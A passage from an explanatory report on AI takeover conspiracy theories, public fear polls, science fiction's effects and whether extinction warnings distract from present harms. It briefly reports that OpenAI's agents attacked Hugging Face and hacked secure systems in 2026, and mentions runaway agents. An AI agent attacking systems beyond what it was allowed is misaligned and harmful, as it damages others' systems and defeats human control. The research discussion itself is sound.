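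People who believed one kind of theory usually believed the other, with a correlation of 0.78 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Belief was higher among those who thought AI could operate without human help (0.32) and lower among those who thought its interests matched people's (−0.19). Belief was not clearly related to how intelligent people thought AI was.

The researchers then ran experiments in which people read about an imaginary app. The descriptions varied in how autonomous the app was, meaning how little input it needed from its users, and in whether it served its users or the company behind it.

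| App and participants | Less autonomous | More autonomous | Serves its users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 people | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Banking chatbot, 400 people | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Shopping app, 797 people in the US and China | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The figures are average belief ratings on the same seven-point scale. Greater autonomy and company control both raised belief in every experiment, though the averages stayed below the midpoint of 4. American participants reported stronger belief than Chinese participants did, apparently because they worried more about privacy.

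The experiments are less conclusive about autonomy than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues say that their descriptions of autonomy involved possible invasions of privacy, and one statement in the questionnaire was that governments or corporations used the app to collect personal information in order to control society. Participants may have reacted more to the data collection than to the autonomy, and a shopping app is also very different from a machine that runs the world.

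Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, developed a longer questionnaire with 30 statements and tested it on 788 Turkish adults. They recruited participants online, through sites such as Facebook and WhatsApp, and the average age was 25, so the results may not hold for Turkey as a whole. Scores correlated with belief in other conspiracy theories (0.51) and with anxiety about losing jobs to AI (0.65). Graduates scored slightly higher than people whose education ended at high school (3.75 against 3.51 out of 5).

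This questionnaire probably doesn't measure only conspiracy belief. One statement on the researchers' original list is that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans. This forecast involves no secret plot, and someone who rejects every rumour about Brussels could agree with it after reading Carlsmith's six premises. If many of the statements measured worry about the future, the strong link with job anxiety would be unsurprising.

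### What AI adds

Most legends about machines need a storyteller to say what the machine wants, but a chatbot can produce a fluent, first-person confession itself. New Humanist observes that chatbots imitate conscious behaviour well enough for people to use them as therapists.

According to VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026), a summary of Zhao's research, people who believe more strongly in conspiracy theories are more likely to attribute intentions and feelings to AI. Either tendency could encourage the other. People who suspect plots may suspect AI of plotting too, or a convincing conversation with a chatbot may make a plot easier to imagine.

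Stories in which a machine wakes up, as Skynet does, may also be frightening partly because audiences assume that a conscious machine will act on its own. In experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Autonomy made the AI seem more threatening than sentience did. But people also tended to assume that a sentient AI was autonomous, more than they assumed that an autonomous AI was sentient.

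Developers also admit that they can't fully explain or predict their systems, which lets storytellers supply a hidden purpose. There is little evidence yet that this is an important cause of suspicion, though it is plausible. Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between conspiracy belief and how transparent people thought AI was. They asked, among other things, whether ordinary people could easily understand an AI's decisions. Learning that the engineers don't understand them either might have a different effect.

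AI is also unusual in that insiders warn about it publicly. The theory that the moon landings were faked requires NASA's engineers to have stayed silent, but current and former employees of AI companies say under their own names that the technology could end humanity. An anonymous insider's claim can then sound like a slightly stronger version of a respectable warning. Andrew Yang's account of self-replicating code, for example, came within days of Amodei's essay.

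Finally, people can earn money from a story they don't believe. X's payments to users, which New Humanist describes, come from advertising in the users' comment threads. An angry correction is a comment too, so a person who replies to a false story may help pay its author.

### What slows a story down

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), a study of 2,190 believers, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand challenged a common doubt among conspiracy theory researchers that evidence can change a believer's mind. Each participant described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group discussed something unrelated.

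Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A drop of that size would take someone from 80% sure to about 64% sure. American University, which describes a chatbot based on this work, says the average conversation lasted 8.4 minutes and one in four users became actively sceptical of their theory. Most participants therefore still leaned towards belief. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

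The facts and arguments in these conversations seem to matter more than who delivers them. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* tested 955 people and found that the dialogue still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on people regarding a computer as neutral. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, a study on health, states in the rest of its title that this happens "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI".

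This is encouraging for theories about AI, where distrust of the messenger could be a serious problem. Someone who thinks a hidden AI controls the internet has reason to distrust a chatbot that denies it. Researchers would need to test such believers separately, perhaps by having a person deliver the same arguments to half of them. All these experiments also studied people who had agreed to take part. Believers who never start the conversation can't benefit from it, and they may already have shared the story.

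Suppressing a story can make it more attractive. In 2010, a user of the forum LessWrong argued that a future superintelligence would punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Reading the argument supposedly put a person in danger. The forum banned discussion of the idea, now known as Roko's basilisk, and according to New Humanist, the ban added to its legend. Anyone who believed the argument would have had good reason not to share it, but it still reached Slate magazine and the television series *Black Mirror*.

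Governments might do better to reduce the threat that makes a story appealing than to deny the story. *The psychology of conspiracy theories and societal challenges* summarises an experiment with 451 people in which a high risk of natural disasters increased conspiracy belief, especially when the capacity to cope with them was low. If the same is true of AI, a public demonstration that a developer can detect and shut down a runaway agent might slow takeover rumours more than another denial would, provided the demonstration is genuine.

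## What the stories do to public fear

In autumn 2026, many people told pollsters they feared that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Films and rumours may have contributed to this fear, but so may the news, because the polls came soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and technology leaders called for a slowdown.

### Fear of AI in autumn 2026

The number of people who seem afraid depends heavily on the question. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which only 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. Both figures can be accurate,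 since people can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely.

Pollsters in Germany and Russia asked similar questions in November. etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports on a survey by Bitkom, a German technology industry association. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) covers one by the polling company Russian Field.

| People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
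|---|---|---|
| US adults, September | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| US adults, October | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% see a high risk |
| 1,006 people in Germany aged 16 and over | An AI that acts on its own could wipe out humanity | 49% fear it |
| 1,800 adults in Russia | Whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control are justified or exaggerated | 59% say justified, 31% exaggerated |

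It is hard to tell whether fear of a takeover is growing, because each poll worded its question differently. Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked a broader question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the share expecting more harm had risen 11 points in a year, to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in September. The increase came before the attack on Hugging Face, which didn't noticeably add to it, although a question about daily life may miss fear of a rare catastrophe.

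An earlier poll, conducted by Reuters and Ipsos in August 2025, came closer to the subject. Of more than 4,400 Americans surveyed, 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI*. But someone could agree because they worry about job losses, without expecting machines to take over. A related difficulty is that AI itself is a varied and shifting concept, as GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* points out.

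The fears people report most often don't closely resemble the plots of films. Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. In April, Chapman University had asked 1,221 Americans about their fears, and AI's effects on politics and on the economy were both among the ten most common, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*.

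The same person's worry can also come from both fiction and real events. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which OpenAI's agents had done in July. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) covers another poll, in which about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. It quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". A poll that records only how worried he is can't show how much of the worry came from the film.

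### Are science fiction viewers more afraid?

The evidence is mixed on whether people who watch more films about AI are more afraid of it, as we would expect if the films cause fear. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, reviewed English-language research published up to 2025 and concluded that science fiction gives people a shared frame for thinking about AI, but that its effects are complex and depend strongly on context.

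The clearest evidence linking these stories to fear comes from a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. The survey can't show whether watching science fiction caused the fear, because people who already worry about machines might choose to watch films about them.

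In a later American survey, Paul Brewer and his colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether people supported AI. Fans who followed technology news supported it more, while fans who often discussed technology supported it less.

The content of the films might matter too. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than viewers of the much more hopeful *Star Trek*. But a person can oppose such weapons for reasons other than fear of an AI takeover, such as the risk that a machine will shoot the wrong people.

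Differences between age groups also don't show whether the stories make people more afraid. Younger people have probably seen more dystopian stories than older people. In Italy, Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca found much greater fear of AI among people born between 1997 and 2003, and attributed it partly to series such as *Black Mirror*. In Germany, however, only 34% of people under 30 feared that AI could wipe out humanity, compared with 61% of those 65 or over, and the Russian poll showed a similar pattern. Young people also tend to use AI more, which could make it more familiar and less frightening. In the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly users feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it.

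#### Believing what films show

People can watch a film without believing it. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, using quotas for age, education and gender that roughly matched the census. They asked about real AI and about AI in particular films, series and games, then tested whether the answers were related.

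People who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically were more likely to see AI as a potential emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than to imagine it taking jobs or watching people. This fits the idea that films draw attention to dramatic dangers and away from ordinary ones. But the causation could partly run the other way, because people who already think robots could destroy humanity will find a film in which they do so more realistic.

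Most of the respondents were optimistic about AI's future. They answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so their opinions may be a poor guide to what people think now that they can use such systems themselves.

#### Eight hopes and fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal grouped stories about AI by four hopes, each paired with a fear. People might live forever but lose their identity, or stop having to work but become unnecessary. AI might fulfil their desires but estrange them from one another, or give them power over others but then rise up against them.

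In 2019, Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal published a representative British survey about these eight narratives. According to Pintér, only freedom from work and very long life produced more excitement than anxiety, so the other two of the four hopes worried people more than they excited them.

The survey is good evidence that people find the common stories about AI unpleasant to contemplate. It is weaker evidence that the stories caused the anxiety, because the idea of a machine uprising would worry people even without films about it. To test whether the stories caused it, researchers would need to compare people who knew a story with otherwise similar people who didn't, which would be difficult because almost everyone in Britain has probably come across at least one of the eight.

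### What people can imagine

Stories might affect what people can imagine even if they don't affect what people expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. None studied science or engineering. The interviewers asked them to describe a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely each was, and separately asked what they thought would happen.

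More than half said the bad future was easier to describe. They could draw on ready-made plots about uprisings and machine dictatorships, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and usually set close to the present, with smart homes and robots that did the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. Some knew the plots only from jokes and conversations. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

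Very few took the films as forecasts. Most thought science fiction exaggerated a real problem, while two thought it highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Those who expected the worst outcomes at all generally thought they were 100 or 200 years away. The later group relied less on films and more on their own experience with chatbots, and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

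The gap could still matter in politics, because people who can't describe a good future will find it harder to demand one. But a shortage of hopeful stories may be only part of the reason the students had difficulty. A good society consists of many arrangements that work, which would be harder to describe in an interview than a disaster that happens in one dramatic scene. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that their sample was small and limited to educated young people in one city.

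### Do warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The worry is that people have limited attention, and talk of extinction draws it away from problems like biased software and fake images. Sceptics were still making this argument in November 2026, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Yann LeCun, for example, considers takeover fears overblown and thinks the biggest danger is that a few owners will control AI and, through it, the information people receive.

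In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument with three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

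The table gives the main effects of reading the catastrophic headlines, as differences from the control group. "Clear" means that the effect remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance alone.

| What participants rated | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
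|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, not clear |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not clear |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was small. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. There was little sign that reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms. Most ratings of those harms rose slightly or hardly changed, except for the borderline fall in May, which did not recur in the larger June experiment. People who had just read about catastrophe still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

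These results count against the idea that a warning about extinction makes an individual care less about present problems. However, participants rated each harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time for debate, so they have to choose between issues. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that attention to long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

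*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could test this by comparing how much money and staff time regulators gave to present harms before and after extinction warnings became prominent.

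Even then, they would need to establish what caused any change. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and so distracts from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about catastrophe. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms by opposing regulation and asking to regulate themselves.

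### Stories compared with arguments

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi used headlines, not films or rumours, and recorded the effect of a single reading, so they can't show what decades of stories do. A better test would give one group a short story about a takeover and another a plain argument with the same premises and conclusion, then measure both groups' beliefs immediately and a month later. Nader, Hoes and their colleagues did not make this comparison.

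In a study that Pintér reviews, Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini showed science fiction films to 128 engineering students. Afterwards, close to half considered a technological takeover realistic. But the published results don't include what the students believed beforehand, so the films may not have changed their views.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings people find most compelling. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

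Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. A message written as a very short story also did badly. It described AI as a good therapist that eventually made someone "doubt what's even real anymore".

This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether the messages change their beliefs. A message ranked last can still worry someone, and the ranking might look different after the attack on Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues still make a plausible case that people respond more readily to a danger they can connect to their own lives. They note that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion, and suggest that it did so partly because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, a kind of precedent that an AI takeover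 lacks.

### Distorting a debate or starting one

In 2018, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published a report on how portrayals of AI affect the public. The report covered policy as well as fear. *AI-powered narrative building for facilitating public participation and engagement* quotes the report's finding that "prevalent narratives, including misleading ones, can influence policymakers". This can happen because politicians respond to stories that voters care about, or because the stories influence the politicians themselves. *WarGames* influenced Reagan in this second way, though the question he asked after seeing it led officials towards a real weakness in computer security.

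A story can mislead by what it leaves out. Isabella Hermann, whose work Pintér reviews, argues that films about humanoid robots and machines that become conscious draw attention away from government surveillance and biased systems. In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Jennifer Chubb and her colleagues complain that the dominant stories misinform people about what AI is.

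Others think stories are necessary even when they are inaccurate. Luke Goode, whose work is also covered in Pintér's review, argues that they help people without technical knowledge discuss a future that would otherwise be too abstract. Emmy Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger found some support for this in 20 British focus groups about new technologies such as stem cell research. Participants often mentioned science fiction as a joke, a metaphor or a quick way to express a serious concern, but seldom as a source of facts. Many of the Budapest students used *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* in the same way.

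The Royal Society's concern therefore applies more to what a policy contains than to whether people discuss the subject at all. Someone can mention a film to raise the possibility of losing control of AI, and an official can then ask which systems have access to weapons or banks. The film does harm if the official bases policy on its plot instead of asking that question.

### Does *The Terminator* discredit sound warnings?

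Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may reject real concerns about AI because they sound like science fiction. A few of their interviewees found such films so negative that they became more positive about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly worry that audiences will associate an AI takeover with superhero villains rather than serious policy.

People in the debate use the comparison to science fiction to belittle warnings. When Hoes announced her results, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts her findings but calls the phrase inappropriate. Kitzinger criticised a similar habit in 2010, arguing that scientists blame science fiction for the public's fears of new technology, which gives them an excuse not to discuss those fears on their merits.

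None of this shows that the comparison changes many minds. Vicsek and Pinter did not test their suggestion, and Young and Carpenter's survey is evidence against it, since people who had watched *The Terminator* were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The film had also been famous for four decades when 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. More might have been concerned without the film, but it clearly hadn't stopped most people from taking the subject seriously.

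James Bingaman and his colleagues came closer to an experimental test. They used text and pictures, including images from films, to present AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box of uncontrollable dangers, and found that the presentation affected people's support for AI. This doesn't show whether a film image makes a sound warning less credible. An editor could test this by publishing the same article with a photograph of a data centre for half its readers and a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger for the other half, then asking both groups whether they believed it.

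### From belief to violence

Fear could also affect what people do. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), a commentary by the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung, warned that violence from conspiracy theories about AI was "practically to be expected". Yeung's main precedent was the false theory that 5G phone signals spread COVID-19, which led people to attack phone masts in Britain. He thought AI would attract similar theories because few people understand how it reaches its answers, and because people are already suspicious of the large companies and government agencies that develop and use it.

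The comparison with 5G is reasonable in one respect, since AI also depends on buildings that an angry person can find. But Yeung gave no date, place or number of incidents, so his prediction would be hard to prove wrong. Because his claim is about motive, an attack on an AI company wouldn't be enough to confirm it. Investigators would also need evidence, such as the attacker's messages or testimony, that the attacker acted out of belief in a secret plot.

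People who attack data centres could have other motives. Birnbaum reports that 65% of Americans oppose the building of AI data centres in their communities, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Someone who damaged a data centre might be angry about an electricity bill or a lost job and have no interest in takeover stories. An attacker might also have read the technical argument and wrongly concluded that it justified violence. Blaming conspiracy theories for every such attack would make them look more dangerous than the evidence supports.

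The polls and experiments can't fill this gap. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to sign a petition, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people sign one or contact a politician. Both actions are lawful and fairly easy, and very few people who would take them would consider violence. A survey of a thousand people is also too small to provide much evidence about behaviour that might involve one person in a million.

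To prevent violence, Yeung recommended that researchers correct false stories early and emphasise scientific agreement, because people accept a claim more readily when they know that experts agree on it. Emphasising agreement about AI takeover is difficult, since experts disagree about whether it could happen. They could still agree publicly on narrower points, such as the lack of evidence that robots killed 29 scientists in Japan.
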